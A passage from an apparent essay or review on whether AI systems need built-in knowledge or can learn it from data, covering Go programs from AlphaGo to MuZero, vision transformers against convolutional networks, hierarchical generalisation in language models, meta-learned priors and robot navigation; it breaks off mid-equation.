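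Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. He argues that people don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white, and they can judge an object's colour under changing light. A network might learn the same thing from a large enough training set, but people would have to collect and label the images, which Brooks considers just as much a way of building in knowledge.

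His other objections are about the resources that learning requires. A network needs millions of examples where a person may need only a handful. Only very large companies can pay for the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Engineers can save power by designing chips for one kind of network, but a new problem may then need a new chip. Brooks wants to compare the total resources each solution uses, including human work.

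The point about convolution barely weakens Sutton's argument, since he had already accepted convolution. The disagreement over computing power matters more, because his argument depends on its continued growth. Brooks cites reports from computer architects that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton still expected computing power to double every 18 months, or grow about a hundredfold in ten years. How long built-in knowledge stays useful depends on which of them is right.

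### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's Go programs are the best test case because each version dropped something that people had supplied to an earlier one. In Go, two players place stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Both programs first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against themselves.

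Their successor AlphaGo Zero saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned from random play by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead that spends most of its effort on promising moves. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position s and repeatedly picks the move a with the highest value of

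Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has found after move a, P(s, a) is the probability the network gives to that move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how much the search explores. The search therefore begins with moves to which the network gives a high probability and shifts towards moves with high average values. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the program updates the averages along the path.

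The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network can learn from it. Training adjusts the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the search's visits, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the search stronger.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It did not use the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected, which is not true of chess. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), searched without using the rules of the game. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, and a trained network predicts how those numbers change after each imagined move, which moves look good and what reward will follow. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play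 in the board games and set a new record on a group of Atari video games.

| Program | Human games | Hand-made Go features | Rules inside the search | Board symmetries | Tree search | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan and Lee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
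| MuZero | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training, but the two differ in too many ways for this result to isolate the effect of human knowledge. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, and played on the same hardware, but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. However, Silver and colleagues don't report how long Master trained, so AlphaGo Zero may owe part of that margin to longer training.

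DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict expert moves. This copy played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours, despite remaining worse at predicting expert moves. This fits Sutton's account of an early gain followed by a plateau. The self-taught program learned without human examples, but a designer could leave those out and still build in a great deal of structure.

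In another experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four networks with different structures on the same self-play games and gave each the same search. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A residual network, in which signals can skip over layers, gained more than 600 points over a plain convolutional one. Using one network to both choose moves and judge positions, instead of two, gained about 600 more. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero led Master by only 327 points. Neither structural change contains any knowledge of Go, and the training data was the same, so this is good evidence for the value of general structure.

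### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus replied that its programmers had built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board symmetries and the rules, so the AlphaGo series showed the value of the right starting structure. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the grid and the symmetries among the knowledge they supplied, so the dispute is mostly about how to classify them.

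Sutton describes tree search as one of the two great general methods, while Marcus describes it as innate machinery. It fits nativism well, because nativists have long held that people are born with machinery for handling tree structures. Both descriptions are accurate. AlphaGo Zero's search is a built-in routine by the test of whether a component is useful before learning. Near the end of a game, a search programmed with the rules can find a winning move even if the network's weights are random.

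Marcus also compared the program with DeepMind's earlier Atari player, which had no rules, no tree search and no representation designed for a particular game. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that system on Go, failed and not reported it. He offered no evidence for this, but he was right that published successes leave out the designs that didn't work. He expected a system that could handle both Atari and board games to need more innate machinery than either system had.

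MuZero, published less than two years later, handled both and had less built in than AlphaZero. Its search is useless before training because the model it uses to look ahead starts out random. MuZero is like a robot that has a shortest-path planner but must learn its own map. In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton suggested that no system in the field yet learns a model and then plans with it, though he added that there was probably some odd counterexample. MuZero seems to be one, although his colleague Khurram Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself.

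Marcus's objection about symmetries does not apply to AlphaZero, and his objection about rules does not apply to MuZero, but his objections about tree search and convolution apply to both. MuZero still received a list of legal moves for the actual position, and it trained by playing real games in which other software enforced the rules. It also learned each game separately. When Patel asked whether this showed a limit of reinforcement learning, Sutton replied that DeepMind had never aimed to build a single agent for all the games.

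Removing search from a finished program is one way to see how much search contributes. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo points with search and 3,055 without it, when its network played whichever move it rated most probable. The lower rating is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 graphics processors. But AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from millions of searches, so its weights already contained much of what search could find.

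In a more extreme case from 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on ten million chess games. It reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people, without any search during play. The network received each position as a line of text, so it had neither convolution nor a board-shaped input. Marcus had written that he would be astonished if a Go program without convolution, or something that does similar work, learned as well in a comparable training time. The chess result shows that a network can learn to play well without convolution, but not that it can do so with comparable training resources. Its training data contained about 15 billion judgements of moves by Stockfish, a chess program that uses deep tree search and draws on decades of human engineering.

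### The price of knowing about Go

Removing one piece of knowledge at a time from a working program shows roughly how much each contributes. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reports such a test on a network that predicted expert moves. The network chose the expert's move 36.8% of the time with all its built-in knowledge and 33.5% with none. Removing reflection symmetry, a general bias, lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, more than removing any single fact about Go. Removing the count of each group's liberties, the empty points next to it, lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and removing the marking of the board's edge made no difference.

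*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that starts from random play, as AlphaGo Zero did, but adds several techniques to speed up learning. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training that used about 1.4 GPU-years of computation. ELF had needed about 74 GPU-years, roughly fifty times as much.

Four of Wu's main improvements were general. One varies the depth of search from move to move, so that the program finishes more games and gets more results. Another, global pooling, passes summaries of the whole board to layers that otherwise process only local patches. This corrects for the assumption of locality, which is a poor one where Go tactics connect distant parts of the board. The same mismatch may explain why AlphaGo Zero was late to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board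 and that human beginners learn early.

Two improvements were specific to Go. KataGo receives extra inputs, such as liberties and ladders, and it learns to predict the final score and the owner of every point as well as the winner. To explain why predicting ownership helps, Wu gives the example of a game lost by misjudging one region. A network trained only on the result has to infer which region caused the loss, whereas the ownership target shows it directly.

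Wu then trained versions that each lacked one technique. Without the ownership and score targets, training took somewhat more than one and a half times as long to reach the same strength. Leaving out the extra inputs had about the same effect, as did leaving out global pooling. Of these, the targets and the inputs are specific to Go. If their effects multiply, a KataGo without both would need about two and a half times as much computing, which is a small part of the fifty-fold saving.

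At Sutton's rate of one doubling every 18 months, growth in computing power would provide the same factor of two and a half in about two years. At the twenty-year doubling that Brooks feared, it would take about 26 years. The factor comes from short runs on one game, and it may shrink with longer training, as Sutton would predict. However, Wu found that the ownership and score targets still helped at the end of the runs, when play was close to professional strength. He also regards these targets as an instance of a general rule, to predict the parts of a result as well as the result itself, so the factor does not come entirely from knowledge specific to the game.

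KataGo also answers Marcus's objection that AlphaGo Zero might need retraining from scratch for a board of a different size. Wu trained a single network on many board sizes and several versions of the rules, and it learned to play them all. The network gained this flexibility through varied practice, without any new innate components.

### Frostbite and two hours of play

The early game-learners needed far more experience than people do, a problem that more computing power does not obviously solve. Brenden Lake and colleagues made this case in 2016 with Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo before the temperature falls to zero. DeepMind's Atari player had practised for about 924 hours but scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two. Lake and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they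 see objects, physical events and agents with goals on the screen, and plan with a model of how these behave. People can also switch goals at once, for instance to getting the lowest possible score.

Researchers later adopted a standard test that allows an agent two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues presented in 2021, was the first agent to beat the average human score under this limit. It modified MuZero in three main ways, the most important of which was to train the model so that its predicted next state matched the state that actually followed. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues exceeded the human average with BBF, an agent that uses no search. It relies on a larger network, repeated training on the same experience, and periodic resets of some of the weights.

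Neither agent had a built-in notion of objects, physics or goals. Their only specific equipment was convolution, slightly shifted copies of the screen images and, in EfficientZero, tree search. So the 2016 gap did not prove that an agent needs a built-in notion of objects to learn most Atari games quickly. But the averages hide large differences between games, because a few very high scores can offset many low ones. On Frostbite itself, EfficientZero scored less than a tenth of the human figure, which is about the same result that the 2016 argument started from.

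The comparison with humans does not test innate knowledge, because an adult who plays Frostbite has already spent decades among objects and has probably played other video games. Scores after two hours cannot show whether people learn quickly because of inborn concepts or because of that earlier experience.

### Computing power and free practice

Sutton's historical comparison has a similar gap, because the winning programs usually had more computing power as well as less human knowledge than the ones they replaced. We therefore can't tell how the older designs would have done with the same computing power. Two earlier Go programs that also learned from self-play suggest that removing human knowledge is not enough to produce strong play. According to Silver and colleagues, NeuroGo had an elaborate network built around Go concepts such as territory and connection, while RLGO used every possible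 3×3 pattern of stones. Both reached only a weak amateur level.

Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main training run for Go used about 41 years of processing time on Google's specialised chips. Sutton can reply that the merit of general methods is that they use such resources well. That is a fair defence of his advice to researchers, who get more computing power over time, but it doesn't establish what an agent needs when its computing power is fixed, as it is for a robot running on a battery.

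Games also suit learning unusually well. The rules never change, the program usually sees everything that matters, and each game ends with a clear result. Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that planning works in Go because people already know how the moves work, whereas elsewhere an agent has to learn what its actions do. MuZero's search did not use the rules, but the program still learned from games that followed them perfectly.

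A program in such a world can practice quickly, and losing does no damage. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in its 40-day run. A robot that took one minute to cross a building would have to walk continuously for about 55 years to make as many attempts.

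## Training experiments on locality and hierarchy

Game-playing programs usually differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell what any single bias contributed. In a controlled training experiment, researchers compare networks that are as alike as possible except for one bias, and they vary the amount of training data. If the network without the bias catches up when given more data, then learning can replace the built-in bias, and the extra data is roughly the amount the bias saves.

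### Convolution and attention

Convolution restricts each output to a small patch of the input, while attention lets each position draw on any other. For every position i, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that position i gives to position j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists. The output at position i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Nothing in this formula favours nearby positions. A transformer stacks many layers of attention, and training determines which positions influence which.

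### Image recognition with more and more data

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts a picture into patches, typically of 16×16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes words. Some locality is built in, because the pixels of a patch enter the network together, but the network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours. It learns a list of numbers for each patch's position. After training, nearby patches had similar lists, so the network had learned the layout of the picture.

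Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained networks on up to 300 million labelled images and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When trained on 9 million images, a vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million it did better. A larger transformer reached 76.5% accuracy when trained only on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, 85.2% with 14 million and 87.1% with 300 million. The best transformer reached 88.6%, compared with 87.5% for a very large convolutional network trained on the same 300 million images, and took about a quarter of the computing time.

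These networks differ in more than locality. *ConViT* (2021), by Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues, came closer to isolating the locality bias by giving a transformer a soft preference for neighbours. Some of the transformer's attention units initially attend to fixed nearby patches, as a convolution would, and each unit has an adjustable gate through which training can turn this preference off. They trained this network and a similar plain transformer on fractions of ImageNet, repeating the smaller sets more often so that the networks always processed the same total number of images.

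| Training images | Plain transformer | Transformer with soft locality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 34.8% | 47.8% | 13.0 points |
| 128,000 | 48.0% | 59.6% | 11.6 points |
| 384,000 | 66.1% | 73.7% | 7.6 points |
| 640,000 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 3.6 points |
| 1.28 million | 79.9% | 81.4% | 1.5 points |

The difference in accuracy nearly vanishes at the bottom of the table, but the saving in data does not shrink as fast. The plain transformer needed 128,000 images to match the accuracy that the model with the bias reached with 64,000, and somewhat under 640,000 to match its accuracy with 384,000. Over this range, the bias had very roughly the same effect as doubling the data. Doubling the data adds less accuracy when data are already plentiful, which is why the bias seems to matter less.

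Training data can also provide some of the benefit of locality. In *Training data-efficient image transformers* (2020), Hugo Touvron and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone but fed it cropped, recoloured and blended versions of the pictures. It scored 81.8%, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues got 77.9% from a network of the same design. The extra pictures didn't have to be collected, but making them relies on human knowledge about images, as a built-in bias does.

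At the largest scale, convolutional networks and vision transformers perform about equally well. For *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. The best reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about what vision transformers achieve with a comparable amount of computing. Keeping convolution did no visible harm, which counts against the view that a built-in bias holds a system back once data are plentiful.

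### Starting without any locality

Vision transformers still divide images into patches. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), Duy-Kien Nguyen and colleagues removed the patches by treating every pixel as a separate item, and their transformers still performed well. This takes more computing time, because attention compares every item with every other. Cutting a 224×224 image into pixels instead of patches multiplies the number of items by 256 and the number of comparisons by about 65,000, so the experiments used small images.

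Fully connected networks have even less structure. In *Scaling MLPs* (2023), Gregor Bachmann and colleagues trained these networks on millions of labelled images, then trained them further on smaller tasks. The networks reached 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and 58% on ImageNet with corrected labels, where ordinary convolutional networks exceed 80%. Scale made up for most of the missing bias on the easier task but not on the harder one. Bachmann and colleagues also found that, for these networks, more of any increase in computing power should go to data than to network size, as one would expect of a learner with weak assumptions. The networks had some help from training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images.

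A network can also learn locality. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), Behnam Neyshabur gave fully connected networks a general preference for few connections, using a training rule that pushes small weights to zero. Although the rule contains no spatial information, the surviving connections clustered into local patches. A network trained this way scored about 85% on CIFAR-10, a record at the time for a fully connected network trained only on that set. The rule does not make different parts of the image share weights, so the network still had to learn each filter separately at each location.

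In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt studied which properties of data lead a network to learn local filters. They trained small fully connected networks to tell apart two kinds of artificial image, which differed in how far correlations between pixels extended. When the images had sharp edges, the networks developed local filters that together covered the whole image. When Ingrosso and Goldt used smooth random images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no edges, each filter spread across the whole image. A network can therefore learn locality from scratch, but only if its data have structure beyond correlations between pairs of pixels.

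### Symmetries that hold exactly

Locality is only a good approximation in photographs, since distant parts of a scene may belong together, but some physical symmetries hold exactly. For example, rotating a set of colliding objects rotates their later motion in the same way. A network f is equivariant under a rotation R if f(Rx) = R f(x), meaning that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way.

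Johann Brehmer and colleagues asked whether such a symmetry is still worth building in when computing power grows. For *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), they trained a transformer that was equivariant by design and a standard one to predict how rigid objects move and collide. The equivariant transformer learned from fewer examples. The standard one could close this gap if it trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies of the data, but processing those copies took more computation. When both had the same computing budget, the equivariant transformer did better at every budget they tested.

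In such experiments, the error often falls as a power of the computing budget C, roughly as a·C^(−α). If two designs have the same exponent α, the better one keeps a constant percentage lead. If one has a larger exponent, its advantage grows with the budget. A thousandfold increase in computing power divides the error by about 4 when the exponent is 0.2, and by about 8 when it is 0.3. Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh found such a difference in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* (2025). They trained networks to predict the forces between atoms, and the networks with built-in symmetry, called equivariant networks, had larger exponents than the others. On this task the built-in symmetry mattered more as scale increased, contrary to what Sutton's history would suggest.

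Developers don't always build in symmetries, though. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in rotational symmetry of its predecessor and learned from randomly rotated examples. A sensible reading is that building in an exact symmetry doesn't reduce accuracy, because the symmetry is never wrong, but the machinery that enforces it can be slow or awkward enough to outweigh the gain. Neither outcome is much evidence about the rougher assumptions an AGI would need for everyday scenes, because most of those assumptions have exceptions.

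### The question-formation test

Researchers can use language to test hierarchical bias separately from locality. English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "will", to the front. "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" Either of two rules would produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which requires grouping the words into phrases.

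To turn a statement into a question, the linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet all learn the hierarchical one, and he concluded that people have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. To test a network, researchers train it only on questions that fit both rules, then ask it about sentences on which the rules differ. A network scores 0% if it follows the linear rule and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule.

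McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, gave this test to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal summary. They trained 100 copies of each design. Changes with no obvious link to grammar had large effects. The GRU, a common type of recurrent network, scored 78% with one form of attention and 17% with another. Scores within a single design ranged from 17% to 90%, although the copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their examples.

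A high score on one task does not prove a general bias, so McCoy and colleagues added a second task. The network had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, choosing "swims" to agree with the zebra or "swim" to agree with the yaks, the nearest noun. On this task, every network that read words in sequence followed the nearest noun, including those that had done well on the question task. Only a network that they built around grammatical trees chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The table gives median scores for GRU networks without attention.

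| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Reads words in sequence | 1% | 4% |
| Reads words in sequence, with brackets marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, with the same crude branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped, with the correct tree for every sentence | 99% | 94% |

The tree-shaped network learned the linear rule perfectly when its training questions clearly followed that rule, so its structure gave it a bias toward the hierarchical rule that data could override. But this bias depended on someone supplying the correct grammatical tree for every sentence, which is much more specific than a general bias toward nested structure. The network with crude trees also processed sentences as nested parts, and it failed. Taken alone, the experiment therefore supports building in fairly specific knowledge of grammar, or at least a separate way to find the right trees.

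### Longer training and a fuller task

Later experiments undermined that conclusion. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary transformers, which have no built-in trees, on the same two tasks. Earlier researchers had stopped training once a network did well on sentences like those in its training data. Murty and colleagues kept going for 300,000 steps, and the networks slowly shifted towards the hierarchical rule long after their accuracy on such sentences had stopped improving. Average scores rose to about 80% on tests where earlier studies had reported less than 20%.

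Murty and colleagues tried transformers with two to ten layers, and those of medium depth succeeded most often. They also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled a tree. The networks that generalised best had the most tree-like computations, but even those that failed to generalise came close to the correct grammatical trees. So a network can represent a sentence's structure fairly well without relying on it.

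Training time was only part of the explanation. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed that Murty and colleagues had also changed what the network had to predict. McCoy and colleagues had scored their networks only on the questions the networks produced. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network must predict every word, including those of the original statement, from the words before it. For a typical pair of statement and question, this means 21 predictions instead of 10.

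Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks. Only language modelling consistently led networks to learn the hierarchical rule. On English questions it averaged about 75%, with some runs reaching 100%. No other objective reached this level when the size of the networks was changed, although one closely related to language modelling came near it on some tasks. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule when it had to predict every word, but not when it had to predict only the question. Much of what had looked like a missing bias in the architecture was therefore an effect of the training task.

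The explanation that Ahuja and colleagues propose relies on simplicity. If a learner only has to pick the first word of a question, the linear rule is simpler. If it has to account for whole sentences, a hierarchical grammar can describe a phrase such as "the dog that can swim" once and reuse it as subject or object, whereas a linear grammar has to describe it again in each position. To test this, they wrote grammars of both kinds and compared

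P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

where the last factor is larger for shorter grammars. Transformers generalised hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher on this measure, and failed to in a case where the linear one did. This is only a correlation over a few datasets, but it suggests that a broad preference for simplicity can produce a hierarchical preference if the task is rich enough. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found something compatible with this on artificial sequences generated from trees. Plain transformers came to approximate the ideal way of inferring the tree, and they picked up short-range relations first and longer-range ones later.

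A network can contain both the linear and the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30% on a test of the hierarchical rule, and switched off selected attention units without changing any weights. Depending on which units they switched off, the remaining subnetwork scored 100%, matching the hierarchical rule, or 0%, matching the linear one. Both subnetworks persisted through most of the training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, the network soon scored perfectly, and they could no longer find a linear subnetwork. On this small artificial language, at most 10,000 unambiguous examples were needed in place of a built-in hierarchical bias.

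### Sentences that children hear

Children hear fewer than 10,000 clear examples and many more than 75 different words. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) on 9.6 million words that English-speaking adults had said to children. Each network then chose among six versions of a question, which differed in which of two auxiliaries was moved to the front and which, if either, was deleted from its original place. LSTMs chose a fully hierarchical version 26% of the time and transformers 27%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice, since two of the six versions counted as hierarchical.

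These networks were trained to predict every word, the objective that worked for Ahuja and colleagues. They had learned a good deal of English and did well on many other tests of grammar. Their failure suggests that predicting every word is not enough when the data are as limited and messy as a child's. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that children either have stronger biases than these networks or get crucial help from something other than the words. The training text leaves out intonation and everything the child sees. Researchers have begun to add visual input, using video from cameras worn by infants. Murty and colleagues did not study small datasets or natural language, so their result does not show that longer training would make a network succeed on data like a child's.

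Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen got a more encouraging result from similar material in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023). They trained transformers on ordinary text and then on the ambiguous questions. Training first on speech to children gave the networks a hierarchical bias with about a tenth of the data that Wikipedia or web text required. Simple sentences may therefore be a good source of the bias even if they do not teach the rule for questions on their own.

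### The dispute over language models' biases

Large language models handle questions of this kind easily, but they learn from far more text than people do. According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, people acquire language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. That is at least ten thousand times as many. Griffiths and colleagues add that models trained on human amounts of text are much less capable, and they take the need for more data as evidence that the models lack human-like biases.

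Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who study language with computational models, had argued that linguists should learn from these models anyway, and 25 commentaries followed. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), they deny that success at scale disproves innate biases. They think it changes which kind of bias is worth looking for. Linguists have often imagined a short list of hard constraints on possible grammars. Language models instead have many soft preferences, some of which help with other tasks. One of these applies the locality from the image experiments to sentences. It is called information locality, and it is a preference for languages in which words that help predict one another are close together.

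Some commentators object that language models can't have the biases that matter, because they learn "impossible" languages, with rules no human language has, as easily as real ones. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, who trained small language models on scrambled or otherwise altered English. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell interpret the results as showing that only two of the altered languages were harder for the models to learn than English, but Futrell and Mahowald reply that all of them were. They also cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as well as real Italian, which suggests that human biases may be soft too.

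On the evidence above, Futrell and Mahowald are right that a learner without built-in grammar can learn hierarchical rules. However, their chief example, the experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, used an artificial language and succeeded about three times in four. It does not explain how a child learns them from so few words. That may not matter to a designer who can collect trillions of words, but it would matter for a robot that had to learn something with no written record.

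### Putting in a bias by training

A designer can give a network a bias through training instead of through its structure. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it learns new ones faster. They began with a program that invents artificial languages by combining a few operations, such as "put A before B" and "repeat one or more times". The bias they wanted to transfer was the program's probability distribution over languages, in which languages that need fewer operations are more probable.

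In each round, the program draws one language and produces a training set and a test set of strings from it. A temporary copy of the network trains on the first set. In its simplest form, with a single step of size α, this changes the network's weights θ to

θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

where L is the error. The copy then takes the test, and the original weights move in the direction that would have made the trained copy do better:

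θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ′)

where β is another step size and ∇ here means the slope with respect to the original θ. The network is not learning any one language. Over 25,000 rounds it acquires starting weights from which a little training goes a long way.

McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 artificial languages it had not been trained on. An identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples to reach the same score. The meta-trained network scored close to a program that explicitly searches through possible grammars, and it took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the search could take up to seven days. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, used the same method to give networks a bias for learning concepts from few examples.

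On real English, the benefit of meta-training depended on the amount of data. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on up to 8.5 million words of speech to children and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which a network is in effect choosing. With about 266,000 words, meta-training lowered the perplexity of a small network from 57.4 to 51.2, or 11%. For a large network, it lowered perplexity by 3% with half of the data and by 0.4% with all of it, from 19.75 to 19.67. But large networks trained on very little English gained almost nothing, perhaps because they needed more English to adapt a bias formed on tiny artificial languages. Although the average gain on the full data was small, the meta-trained network still did better in most tests of rare constructions, deeply nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

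*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the method transfers a prior at all. Well and colleagues argue that a Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses that continues to influence learning, while meta-learning only chooses a starting point. The review *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes such starting weights as a learned prior, but Well and colleagues answer that the proof behind this description covers only much simpler models. Whether the weights count as a prior matters little for the choice between biases and routines, since favourable starting weights are an inductive bias either way.

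The experiments by Well and colleagues are more damaging. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues extended this to about 55 passes, the network began to memorise its examples and did worse on new strings. Longer training helped the networks of Murty and colleagues, but those had 100,000 sentences to learn from, while this network had 10 or 100 strings. Well and colleagues also criticise the original score because it considers only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. They tested the network on a language in which each string is a run of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 examples with up to 16 A's, the network got a perfect score on the frequent strings but could not match the number of B's to the number of A's beyond 38. The grammar-searching program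 had found the exact rule, which works for any number.

In the same data, after only ten examples, with at most four A's, the network could match the numbers up to 51, farther than after 1,000 examples. Much of its ability to count must therefore have been in the starting weights, and further training slightly damaged it. This fits the findings of Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, which examined networks trained in this way. They found that meta-training had left usable mechanisms such as counters in the network, but no general preference for simple languages. Meta-training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000 different ones. If they are right, a method meant to instil a general bias supplied something closer to a built-in routine.

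Meta-learning can also instil a bias the designer did not intend. For *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), people filled in patterns on 4×4 grids that they thought followed a very simple rule. A neural network then produced other grids with similar statistics but no human rule behind them. An agent trained for a million episodes to uncover the hidden patterns on the human grids still did better on new machine-made grids than on new human ones, while people did better on the human ones. The agent had learned the statistics without the rules. It behaved more like people when it also had to predict how people described the grids in words. Mechanical descriptions that listed the position of every coloured square helped less.

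## Navigation: agents with and without a built-in map and planner

Navigation is the standard example of a skill that may need a built-in routine. Engineers have given robots built-in software for mapping and route planning for decades, and more recently researchers have trained networks to navigate without it. Both kinds of agent can attempt the same task in the same building, so navigation is one of the few areas where researchers can directly compare a built-in routine with its learned replacement.

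Researchers mostly set one of two tasks. In PointGoal navigation, an agent starts somewhere in an unfamiliar building and must reach certain coordinates, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of its start. In ObjectGoal navigation, it must find any object of a named kind, such as a bed. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. A stricter measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also penalises detours. Ieong and Tang (2025), in *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation*, give it as

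SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ)

For attempt i, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, Lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and Pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that walks 20 metres to reach a goal when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5 for that attempt.

### The classical pipeline

A classical robot repeats four steps: it estimates its position, updates its map, chooses where to go next, and plans a path there. The first two steps depend on each other, because the robot needs its position to draw the map and needs the map to correct its position. Engineers therefore solve them together, with a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Raychaudhuri and Chang (2025), in *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI*, describe it with two equations, one for how the robot moves and one for what it should observe:

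xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ) + wₜ

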